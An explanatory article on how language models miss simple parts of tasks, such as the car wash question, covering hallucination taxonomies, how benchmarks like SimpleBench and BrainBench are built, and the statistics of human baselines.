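# Language-model answers that miss simple parts of a task: how the errors are measured and detected

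## What counts as missing a simple part of a task

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes write a fluent, well-organized answer that misses something almost anyone would notice. A well-known example is a question that was circulating online by February 2026: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces it to a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kevin, who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and got the answer "walk" from all four.

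The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, gave a typical wrong answer in *I Want to Wash My Car*, a poll of 35 models by Opper, a company that sells access to many of them. It advised walking, saying the short distance made that "simpler, quicker overall, and more sensible than driving." It also compared 50 meters to half a city block and said that getting into a car, starting it and parking it would usually take longer than the walk. All of this is more or less true, but the advice is useless because the customer would arrive without the car.

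An answer to this question can mention the relevant fact and still be wrong. Jo sorted the failures of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that about 70% considered only distance. Roughly another 20% added supporting reasons, such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% or so acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

### Three conditions

Call an answer a *simple-feature error* when all of these hold:

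1. The answer is fluent, and the model offers it as complete.
2. The answer gets a feature of the task wrong.
3. A competent person would see that feature at once, without special knowledge.

A "feature" is anything an answer has to get right to be correct, such as an unstated physical precondition, a stated word limit, or the number of mugs in a photograph. Leaving a feature out counts as getting it wrong.

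The first condition is there because a fluent answer doesn't warn the reader that the reasoning may be poor. When a person writes a clear, orderly paragraph about a problem, the reader can usually assume that the writer understands it. That inference is much weaker for a language model. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, cites an argument by Mahowald and colleagues that a model can write well and still reason poorly.

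The third condition is the hardest to apply because it is a claim about people, whose answers can surprise the tester. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that when the firm Rapidata put the car wash question to 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving. The rest probably know where a car has to be for washing, but they had two buttons and, as Wunderlich puts it, "no time to think." The condition is best read to mean that a person who reads with ordinary care needs only everyday experience to get the feature right. Some people may still get it wrong, and anyone who calls a question easy should report how actual people scored on it.

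Benchmark designers use similar criteria. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions aimed at people with no more than high-school knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, accepts a question only if the task and the failure are easy to explain, a person can solve it by common sense or perception, and a failure by a leading model looks absurd, a property called "shock value." The second requirement is close to the third condition above. Shock value is a good reason to care about these errors but a poor criterion for defining them, because it depends on what reviewers expect of a model, and those expectations rise with each release.

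### Four cases

The car wash answer meets all three conditions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the suspected cause "salience bias", in which a conspicuous detail, here the 50 meters, draws the model away from an unstated requirement. The three conditions concern only the task and the answer, so a tester can apply them without a theory of what happened inside the model.

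Suppose a manager asks for a report that compares three heat-pump suppliers and gives the warranty period for each. The report has headings, a cost table and a sensible recommendation, but it omits the third supplier's warranty period. This is also a simple-feature error, because the request stated the requirement, the report looks finished, and anyone who compares the two can see the gap. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, which says that earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request or of earlier constraints when a user sent new instructions partway through. OpenAI presents the new model as better at this.

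A wrong birth year for an obscure nineteenth-century botanist is an ordinary factual mistake, not a missed simple part of the task, because a reader would have to look the botanist up to notice it. The error would count if the answer also had the botanist dying before that year, or if the user had given the correct year in the request, because a careful reader could then notice it without looking anything up.

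An open refusal doesn't meet the first condition. If the model only says it can't help with the car wash question, the user learns nothing but isn't misled. Refusing an easy question is still a fault, but a tester should count it separately. Wu and colleagues do this in a test where each item describes a plan that cannot work, so the right response is to decline and explain why. They pass a response if it identifies the problem and declines for a sound reason, and they use a separate label for responses that decline without showing an understanding of what is wrong.

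### Easy tasks and easy parts of hard tasks

The car wash question is easy as a whole. So is a published example from Humanity's First Exam, in which the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In both tasks, a person who can see the relevant feature can give the full answer, because there is nothing else to do.

The supplier report, by contrast, might take a skilled person a day to write, but checking that it has three warranty periods takes a minute. The "competent person" in the third condition only has to be competent at the feature being checked, so an office junior who could not have written the report can still catch the omission.

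Kelly and colleagues began with a trial set of 500 questions and found that their broad categories often led to questions that tested several skills at once. They therefore wrote each new question to test a single skill. This is a sound way to diagnose a specific weakness, but it doesn't measure how often a model misses an easy requirement while doing a hard task. The questions from Wu and colleagues come a little closer to that situation. They hide a simple impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, inside a request full of numbers that make it look like a calculation problem.

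Long tasks also give a model more chances to make errors. Suppose a report has 20 simple requirements, and a model meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about a third of such reports would contain at least one simple-feature error. Real requirements are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a model that looks nearly perfect on single easy questions could often produce flawed reports.

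### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next *token* is. A token is usually a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting it to improve its predictions.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, gives a small example using the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia invents a language with 17 tokens: one for each of the fifteen tiles, one for the empty square, and a period to mark that the puzzle is solved. The first 16 tokens of a "sentence" describe the starting board, and each token after that names the next tile to slide, until the period. A model that predicts the next token well in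 this language is also choosing the next move.

The program usually writes an answer by *sampling*. It picks one token at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Jo ran the car wash question at a temperature of 0.7, reasoning that at zero nearly all the runs would come out the same way, which would hide differences between versions of the prompt (the text given to the model).

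Because of sampling, one model can give different answers to the same question. Wunderlich ran the car wash question ten times on each model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both answers. In some runs it recommended driving because the car had to be at the car wash, and in others it recommended walking because 50 meters is a short distance. A single run could therefore give the wrong impression of the model. A screenshot of one bad answer shows that the error can happen but is very little evidence of how often it does.

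Each new token also depends on the ones before it, including those the model wrote itself. Once the model has written "walk", it is likely to continue with reasons for walking. In *reasoning mode*, which some developers call thinking, the model writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. If it writes in one of those steps that the car has to be there, it can base its final recommendation on that fact. Extra reasoning often helps, though Kelly and colleagues found far smaller gains on questions about images than on questions about text and symbols.

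A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models' scores can be compared. Most well-known benchmarks are built to be hard. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores have almost no room left to improve. The score is good evidence that the model can do difficult mathematics. A person who could solve such problems would mostly get easy questions right too, but this may not be true of a model.

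### Uneven ability

Language models can fail at parts of a task that people find easy, even when they can do parts that people find hard. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence" or the "jagged frontier." Kelly and colleagues credit the second phrase to work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

An extreme example comes from November 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it "working with Claude," Anthropic's model, according to a statement that Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities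 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after that, Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, with results showing that leading models still miss questions like the ones about coffee mugs.

The contrast is real, but its two sides are measured differently. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with an expert guiding the model. The proof shows what a model can achieve with many attempts and good help. On an easy benchmark question, the model makes separate, unaided attempts, and every miss counts. Kelly and colleagues' central point is that their benchmark, unlike most, measures a model's worst performance rather than its best.

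The best models miss easy questions less often than the mockery of car wash answers might suggest. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, which requires correct answers across repeated attempts and close variants of each question, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model with the near-perfect mathematics score. When the strongest models of late 2026 fail an easy question, then, they mostly fail it occasionally rather than every time.

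Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam's error rates will be higher than those for easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a leading model used only for text should make fewer slips than the overall score implies.

The uneven boundary between what models can and can't do also moves. SimpleBench's page once stated that ordinary people, at 83.7%, outscored every model tested, including the best, Claude Fable, at 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since struck out that statement. The human score came from nine people, so the lead was never very secure.

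## Placing the error in a hallucination taxonomy

Researchers usually classify wrong answers from language models as *hallucinations*. Much of the published evidence on errors in simple parts of a task therefore appears in papers on hallucination, mixed with evidence on invented citations and wrong dates. A tester has to know which errors each paper's definition covers to use this evidence.

A hallucination taxonomy sorts answers by what they conflict with, such as a supplied text, an instruction or the facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that this does not account for the reader. Two false statements get the same label even if a user ignores one and acts on the other. The definition of a simple-feature error depends on what a competent person would notice, not on what the answer conflicts with. Such an error can therefore fall into almost any class of hallucination,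 though the car wash answer arguably falls into none.

### Conflict with a source text

The older of the two main divisions comes from work on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by computer programs and one by a journalist. The annotators marked any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination and sorted it into one of two classes.

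An *intrinsic hallucination* misuses material from the source. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan, but a program's summary of it began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan." An *extrinsic hallucination* adds material the source does not contain. Another program's summary dated the same election to 2016, a year that does not appear in the article.

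The year was correct, and it also appeared in the journalist's summary. Maynez and colleagues called such additions factual hallucinations and argued that a good summary may contain them. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. More than 70% of the summaries had a hallucination, either intrinsic or extrinsic, but the programs date from 2020 or earlier, so these rates are out of date.

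*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extended the division to translation, dialogue and other tasks, and most later papers use its wording. It calls output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic.

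The two definitions are similar but can classify the same error differently. The phrase "former London mayor" garbles material from the London article, so it is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition. It is arguably extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, because the article does not say whether Khan had ever been mayor and the phrase therefore does not contradict it.

### Conflict with the facts

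The older division of hallucinations depends on comparing an answer with a source text, but people often ask chatbots questions without supplying one. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a different division in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

A *factuality hallucination* conflicts with real-world facts or has no basis in them. One example is an answer that names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the first practical telephone. Another is an answer that attributes the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to the building of the Eiffel Tower.

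A *faithfulness hallucination* conflicts with what the user supplied or with the rest of the answer. It has three subtypes:

- **Instruction inconsistency.** The user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris.
- **Context inconsistency.** A supplied passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in mountain ranges.
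- **Logical inconsistency.** While solving 2x + 3 = 11, the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

All three are also simple-feature errors, because a reader can spot them from the exchange alone. Factuality hallucinations are less often simple-feature errors, since the reader needs a fact from outside the exchange to spot them.

The two divisions agree when the user supplies a source and the answer contradicts it. The wrong Ebola date, for example, is both an intrinsic hallucination and a context inconsistency. They differ in other cases. The year 2016 was an extrinsic hallucination but not a factual error. The claim about Edison is a factual error, but it can't be classed as intrinsic or extrinsic because there is no source to compare it with. The untranslated question and the mishandled equation don't clearly fit the older division, because neither misreports a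 document.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji (lead author of the 2022 survey) and colleagues (2025) object that Huang and colleagues use "hallucination" for two different problems. They reserve the word for output that conflicts with information the model had access to, either in its training data or in the user's input. They treat factuality separately, as whether the output is correct according to an outside reference.

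Bang and colleagues use the Olympics to show how a hallucination differs from a factual error. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks in late 2024 where the latest Summer Games were held. The answer "Tokyo" is false because Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. Suppose instead that the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

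Their main reason is that the two problems need different remedies. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is unsure, but that doesn't teach it any facts. Giving it current documents does. This reasoning seems right, but the definition is hard for outside testers to apply because they usually cannot search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every major model has seen, and ask about things that don't exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses their tests.

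Bang and colleagues also keep the word "extrinsic" but redefine it as inconsistent with the training data. Other papers redefine the older terms differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, counts both contradiction of the input and logical inconsistency within the output as intrinsic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a definition based on causes, in which "intrinsic" means the model is at fault and "extrinsic" means the knowledge is at fault. A published "intrinsic hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without the paper's definition.

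### Finer categories, and no agreed scheme

Later schemes mostly subdivide the classes of Huang and colleagues. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines one of the most detailed schemes, with 11 categories for training a model to detect hallucinations.

| Conflict with | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Task type inconsistency | The model performs a different kind of task |
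| Instruction | Task requirement inconsistency | The output misses a stated format, length, subject or tone |
| Supplied text | Contradiction with input content | The output is incompatible with the text |
| Supplied text | Baseless information | The output adds unsupported material to a task limited to the text |
| Supplied text | Information omission | The output leaves out details that a complete account needs |
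| Itself | Contradiction within output content | Statements clash, or the reasoning is flawed |
| Itself | Structural incoherence | The output is repetitive or disjointed |
| Known facts | Factual recall error | A single fact is wrong |
| Known facts | Factual inference error | The output muddles facts, for example by swapping cause and effect |
| Known facts (invention) | Fabricated entity | The output introduces a person, thing or concept that doesn't exist |
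| Known facts (invention) | Fictional attribution | The output invents a claim or quotation about something real |

Of the categories added to the taxonomy, task requirement inconsistency and information omission are the useful ones for simple-feature errors. Maynez and colleagues defined a hallucination as a span of text that the source does not support. An omission leaves no such span for an annotator to highlight in a summary.

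Finer categories are also harder to apply. To build their test set, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen category into correct answers. Pairs of annotators, drawn from the researchers themselves, then judged whether each error fitted its category and met some further criteria. Although the errors had been generated to fit the categories, the two annotators agreed only about 81% of the time. The larger of the team's detectors, built on the 2024 model Qwen2.5-14B, distinguished hallucinated answers from sound ones with 89% accuracy and identified the exact category with 83% accuracy. It did much worse on factual recall and factual inference errors, with scores of about 36 and 27 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The detector often labeled these answers as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of background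 knowledge.

Another approach classifies errors by how stable they are rather than by what the answer conflicts with. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count only confident wrong answers as hallucinations and split them in two. An error is a *semantic illusion* if some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer from the same model, and a *confabulation* if none does. A question that the model never gets right but sometimes answers with open doubt goes into a third class, expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination.

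The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The car wash question is closely similar, since in both cases a familiar pattern in the question leads the answerer to miss something they can otherwise get right.

Kim and colleagues also checked how other researchers use the word "hallucination" in 91 text-based papers that had it in the title, drawn from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting it as different from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so. The sample is small, but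 that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

There is no standard scheme for classifying hallucinations, so a tester has to choose one and state it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, calls a precise definition "challenging" because the errors are so varied and people interpret them subjectively, but it offers a working definition. Bang and colleagues report that existing benchmarks often don't specify which hallucinations they test, or use categories that are inconsistent with one another.

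### A classification procedure

For simple-feature errors, the classes of Huang and colleagues are a reasonable base, with one class added at the end. A tester who already knows that an answer is faulty can ask these questions in order:

1. Does the model decline, or say that it may be wrong? If so, record avoidance or expressed uncertainty and stop.
2. Does the answer break or skip something the user asked for in words? That is an instruction inconsistency.
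3. Does it contradict text that the user supplied, or add to that text when the task forbids additions? That is a context inconsistency.
4. Does it contradict itself, or draw a conclusion that its own steps rule out? That is a logical inconsistency.
5. Does it state something false about the world? That is a factuality error.
6. If none of these apply, what does the user's goal require that the answer fails to provide? Write that condition down and record a missed unstated condition.

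An answer can get several labels from questions 2 to 5. It is best to record them all, or just the first if a table has room for only one. Whether the error is also a simple-feature error is a separate question.

The first example is the report on heat-pump suppliers that leaves out one of the three warranty periods. The user asked for all three, so under question 2 the error is an instruction inconsistency. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, it is a task requirement inconsistency. If the user had also supplied a brochure containing the missing figure, the error would also count as information omission. "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" don't apply, because the report makes no claim about the missing period.

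A summary that reverses its source is the easiest case to classify, and there is little disagreement about it. In Cossio's example, an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary claims that they rejected it. This is a context inconsistency under question 3 and an intrinsic hallucination under the older division. The answer to question 5 is also yes, because the claim is factually false. Bang and colleagues would also count it as a hallucination.

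Miscounted letters are harder to place. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) give an example in which the user supplies the sequence "a a b b a c c d a" and asks how many times "a" appears. The model says three, but the right number is four. The answer misreports text the user supplied, so question 3 gives context inconsistency. But "the sequence contains three a's" is also a false statement, which question 5 would catch. If the model had first listed all four and then written "three", question 4 would apply. The error could also arguably be called a calculation error, one of six classes in a scheme that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. The procedure gives a usable label, but two careful testers could easily label this error differently.

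In the car wash example, the user asked whether to walk or drive, so "walk" follows the instruction. There is no source document. The user did write that they want to wash the car, but advice to walk doesn't deny this, although it makes washing the car impossible. The typical answer is consistent with itself and makes no clearly false claim. The answer to questions 2 to 5 is therefore no, and the label comes from question 6, because the car has to be at the car wash.

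In a few of the failures in Jo's runs, the model acknowledged this condition and still recommended walking, which is a logical inconsistency. In a sample answer printed by Wu and colleagues, the model says the question is trickier than it sounds, recommends walking, and adds that the only reason to drive would be trouble with mobility. That last claim is false, so question 5 applies. All these answers make the same underlying mistake, but small differences in how much else the model wrote can change their labels.

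If "instruction" included everything the user's goal requires, the car wash answer would be an instruction inconsistency and testers wouldn't need the extra class. But nearly every unhelpful answer would then be an instruction inconsistency too, and the category would no longer distinguish skipping a stated requirement from missing an unstated one.

The unstated conditions can be sorted further. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, divide them into five families:

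- *presence*, where an object has to be at the destination
- *capability*, where the chosen means cannot do the job
- *validity*, where the plan violates a precondition
- *scope*, where the service doesn't offer what the user needs
- *procedural*, where the plan misses a step or a time window

Fourteen models answered 142 questions with such conditions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the presence questions, which include the car wash question, and between 82% and 93% on each of the other four families. A single label for all missed conditions would have hidden that difference.

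### Hallucination or reasoning failure

Researchers disagree about whether an answer like "walk" is a hallucination. The broadest definitions include it. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) has a class called logic-based hallucination, in which every statement may be correct but a bad inference makes the output unreliable. The survey explicitly extends this class beyond formal logic to "implicit assumptions" and context. The car wash answer fits this description very well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* similarly describes reasoning hallucinations as output that looks logically valid but contains reasoning errors, and warns that they are harder to detect than ordinary hallucinations.

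Song and colleagues instead classify counting errors and failures of physical common sense as reasoning failures in their survey. They cover hallucination only in an appendix on failures that are not reasoning failures, where they use the term for fluent, confident text that is factually wrong or made up. They don't discuss the car wash question, but it would fit best in their section on physical common sense, which covers what a model fails to grasp about objects when it works from text alone. Wu and colleagues also describe the error as one of commonsense reasoning. According to Jo, commenters discussing the original post on the forum Hacker News connected the error to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how a program can tell which unstated facts matter.

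The best argument for a separate category is that the remedies differ. If a model names the wrong inventor of the telephone, an encyclopedia article will help. An article would not help in the car wash case, since models can evidently already state that the car has to be there. The best argument against a separate category is that the two overlap. Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance "or factual correctness", and the last of these includes ordinary factual errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes an error that fits both categories, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but writes down a false fact partway through its reasoning because the surrounding text has misled it.

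Current definitions of hallucination classify the same one-word answer differently. Kim and colleagues would count a confident "walk" as a hallucination because it doesn't match the correct answer. The same answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered both ways in Wunderlich's runs, would be a semantic illusion. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, it is hard to see what in the input or training data the answer conflicts with. The answer fits none of Huang and colleagues' subtypes unless the model adds a false or contradictory remark.

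On balance, the plain car wash answer is better called a reasoning failure than a hallucination. A hallucination is supposed to conflict with something a checker can point to, but here the checker first has to work out the missing condition. The label describes only the answer and doesn't establish what went wrong inside the model.

### What the choice of label changes

First, the definition of hallucination changes the count. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Forty state a false fact, 25 contradict a supplied document, 20 skip a stated requirement, and 15 miss an unstated condition. A paper that equates hallucination with factual error would report 40 hallucinations. One that follows Huang and colleagues would report 85, and one that includes logic-based hallucinations would report all 100. The definition that Kim and colleagues recommend would exclude answers that openly admit doubt.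 A company could therefore more than halve its model's reported hallucination rate by changing only the definition.

Error rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers count the same classes of error. The simplest safeguard is to report each class separately, so that readers can add up the ones they care about. Readers can also then see when factual errors have fallen, perhaps because of a better search tool, while the number of skipped requirements has stayed the same.

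The label also affects which detector a tester picks, because each kind of detector needs something to compare the answer to. A factuality error is checked against an outside reference, a context inconsistency against the supplied document, and a skipped requirement against the user's request. For an unstated condition, there is nothing to compare the answer to until somebody writes the condition down. Xu and colleagues trained their detector on errors made to fit their 11 categories, and a missed condition is not one of them. The nearest category is contradiction within output content, which mentions flawed reasoning, but a typical car wash answer is coherent. A tester who runs such a detector and finds few errors has therefore learned little about errors like the car wash one.

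A detector aimed at the right class of hallucination may still respond to the wrong signal. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. This is a serious weakness for detecting simple-feature errors, because the model by definition presents these answers as complete.

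## Writing test questions that people find easy

Existing detectors are poorly suited to simple-feature errors, so testers mostly look for these errors by asking questions whose answers they already know. People wrote the best-known sets of such questions by hand. The meaning of a model's score on one of these sets depends on how the writers chose the questions and whether they checked that people find them easy.

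### From a bad answer to a test question

Testers usually start with a bad answer that somebody found funny. They identify the kind of mistake, write new questions likely to cause it, decide on the correct answers in advance, and then ask several models the questions.

*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, May 2024) introduced an early set of this kind, with 30 short questions on logic, space, language and similar subjects. Williams and Huckle reported that well-regarded models did badly on tasks that people find easy, and that better prompts could reduce some of the errors. The results are dated, since every model tested came out before 2025, but later sets are built in much the same way.

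*BrainBench*, which Yuzhe Tang of the Georgia Institute of Technology released in March 2026, is more systematic. Tang gathered failures from earlier benchmarks, online lists of AI mistakes and some exploratory testing, then sorted them into 20 categories by the shortcut that leads to the wrong answer. For each category, Tang described the tempting shortcut, why it fails and the correct reasoning, then wrote five questions, for a total of 100. Some questions are one line long, while others hide the flaw in a longer story with bad advice that sounds expert, much as Wu and colleagues hide an impossible plan among numbers.

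Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *Blind-Spots-Bench* from questions submitted by students. In October 2025, they asked each student in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, for five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. The students sent in about 287. The team removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily, and clarified ambiguous wording. The final set, published in July 2026, has 235 questions. A little under half are text only, and the rest ask the model to interpret or draw a picture.

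A group of students will probably think of failures that a single author wouldn't, but their questions cover skills unevenly. Spatial reasoning comes up 53 times, while some other skills have only a handful of questions.

### One defensible answer

Tang set three criteria for a question. An average adult should get it right within seconds, it should trigger the shortcut its category describes, and its correct answer should not be a matter of opinion. The third is harder to meet than it seems, because a short question leaves a lot unstated.

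In one of Tang's examples, the user's internet connection is down, and the user asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The official answer is to call, since googling requires a connection. But most people have a phone with mobile data, so a model that recommends googling on a phone hasn't missed anything. In another example, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The official answer is to sail, but a damaged boat may not be fit to sail, and a sensible owner might walk over first to ask. The car wash question is better because few ordinary readings make walking the right choice.

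The well-known question of whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 has the same weakness, because the answer is no for decimal numbers and yes for software versions. Alvy (2025) includes it in *Preguntas trampa para «ir a pillar» a los LLM*, a Spanish list of questions for tripping up new models.

The best protection is to have someone other than the writer try to defend each wrong answer before the question is given to any model. If a defense needs only everyday facts, the writer should add a detail that rules it out, for example that the user has no other way to get online but can still make calls. Each added detail makes the question longer and may give the answer away.

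For each question, Santelmo and colleagues write an answer key that lists the expected answer, the conditions a correct response must meet, and the common wrong answers. At least three people suggest errors to include. The key can't fix an ambiguous question, but writing it requires the question writers to decide what counts as correct before they see most of the answers.

Multiple choice is another solution. SimpleBench has 213 questions with six options each, and its standard prompt includes instructions to pick "the most realistic answer" and, for most models, to think step by step. The official answer then only has to be better than the other five. But few ordinary users would give a model that hint, so it may score higher on the test than it would in an ordinary chat.

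Each SimpleBench question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, scored 10.7% on the leaderboard, which shows that the wrong options can lead a weak model to score below chance.

### No special knowledge

Some questions that circulate as easy are famous because people get them wrong. Alvy's list, which describes its questions as childish, includes the Linda problem. The problem describes an outspoken single woman of 31 and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but most people in the original psychology experiments chose it. A model that also chooses it has made a mistake, but not a simple-feature error, because a competent person often wouldn't notice the mistake at once.

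At least two of Tang's categories may have this problem. One covers "folk-physics misconceptions", which are by definition mistakes that many people make. The other involves exponential growth, as in the puzzle about a patch of lily pads that doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48. Many people say it covered half the lake on day 24, but the answer is day 47. The eight models in *BrainBench* averaged 95% on the growth questions, their best result in any category. It's quite possible that ordinary people would do worse.

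A *human baseline*, the score of a stated sample of people on the same questions, would show whether people find them easy. Tang acknowledges not having a formal one, as do Santelmo and colleagues. Tang still writes that "every human immediately recognizes" that a rental car must be driven back to the agency. That claim is too strong, since nearly three in ten of Rapidata's 10,000 respondents chose to walk to the car wash.

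### What nine people can support

SimpleBench has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. According to an early version of the SimpleBench page, English-speaking people could score over 90%.

According to a summary by the browser company Tabbit, the nine participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions from SimpleBench. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question, which is enough for a meaningful average over the whole set but not enough to show that any particular question is easy.

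The average is also imprecise. If the 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225), or about 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 79% to 89%. The true uncertainty is larger, because answers from the same person aren't independent and nine people may not be typical.

Models have meanwhile improved a great deal on the set:

| Model | When | Score |
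|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 (history) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Leader until June 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| *Nine people* | | *83.7%* |

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded the change of leader in June. The September score comes from Tabbit's September 8 copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Each model's score is an average over five runs.

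Ordinary people scored twice as high as o1-preview, a gap large enough to be clear from a sample of nine people. The sample is too small to confirm that people were still 1.8 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in June, or 2.9 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in September. All the 2026 scores in the table lie inside the confidence interval for people, so the best models now seem to do about as well as ordinary people on this set, but we can't tell from these data in which month they caught up.

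An average of 83.7% also means that people got about one answer in six wrong. Some of those mistakes were probably careless, but others may have occurred because the question was hard or its official answer was dubious. A tester needs several people's answers to each question to distinguish these causes.

The number of people needed to test a question depends on how low an error rate the tester wants to claim. If 20 people answer a question and all get it right, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar people would miss it. To bring that figure below 5%, 59 people must all answer correctly. A set of 100 questions would then need 5,900 answers, fewer than Rapidata collected for the car wash question alone. The people should see the same wording and options as the model and have time to read them, or some of their errors may come from rushing.

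### Small numbers on the model's side

Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode did best in *BrainBench*, with 80.3% accuracy and 74.0% consistency (the share of questions a model got right in every run). GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode came next after the Claude models, with 74.0% accuracy and 64.0% consistency. GPT-4o, a 2024 model included for comparison, had 39.7% accuracy.

The paper reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which for 100 questions means three runs. The results support three runs. The best model's accuracy is given as 241 correct responses out of 300, and category scores such as 73% and 87% correspond to 11 and 13 out of 15, as expected for five questions asked three times each. The consistency figures therefore show how often a model answered a question correctly in all three runs, and they would probably be lower over ten.

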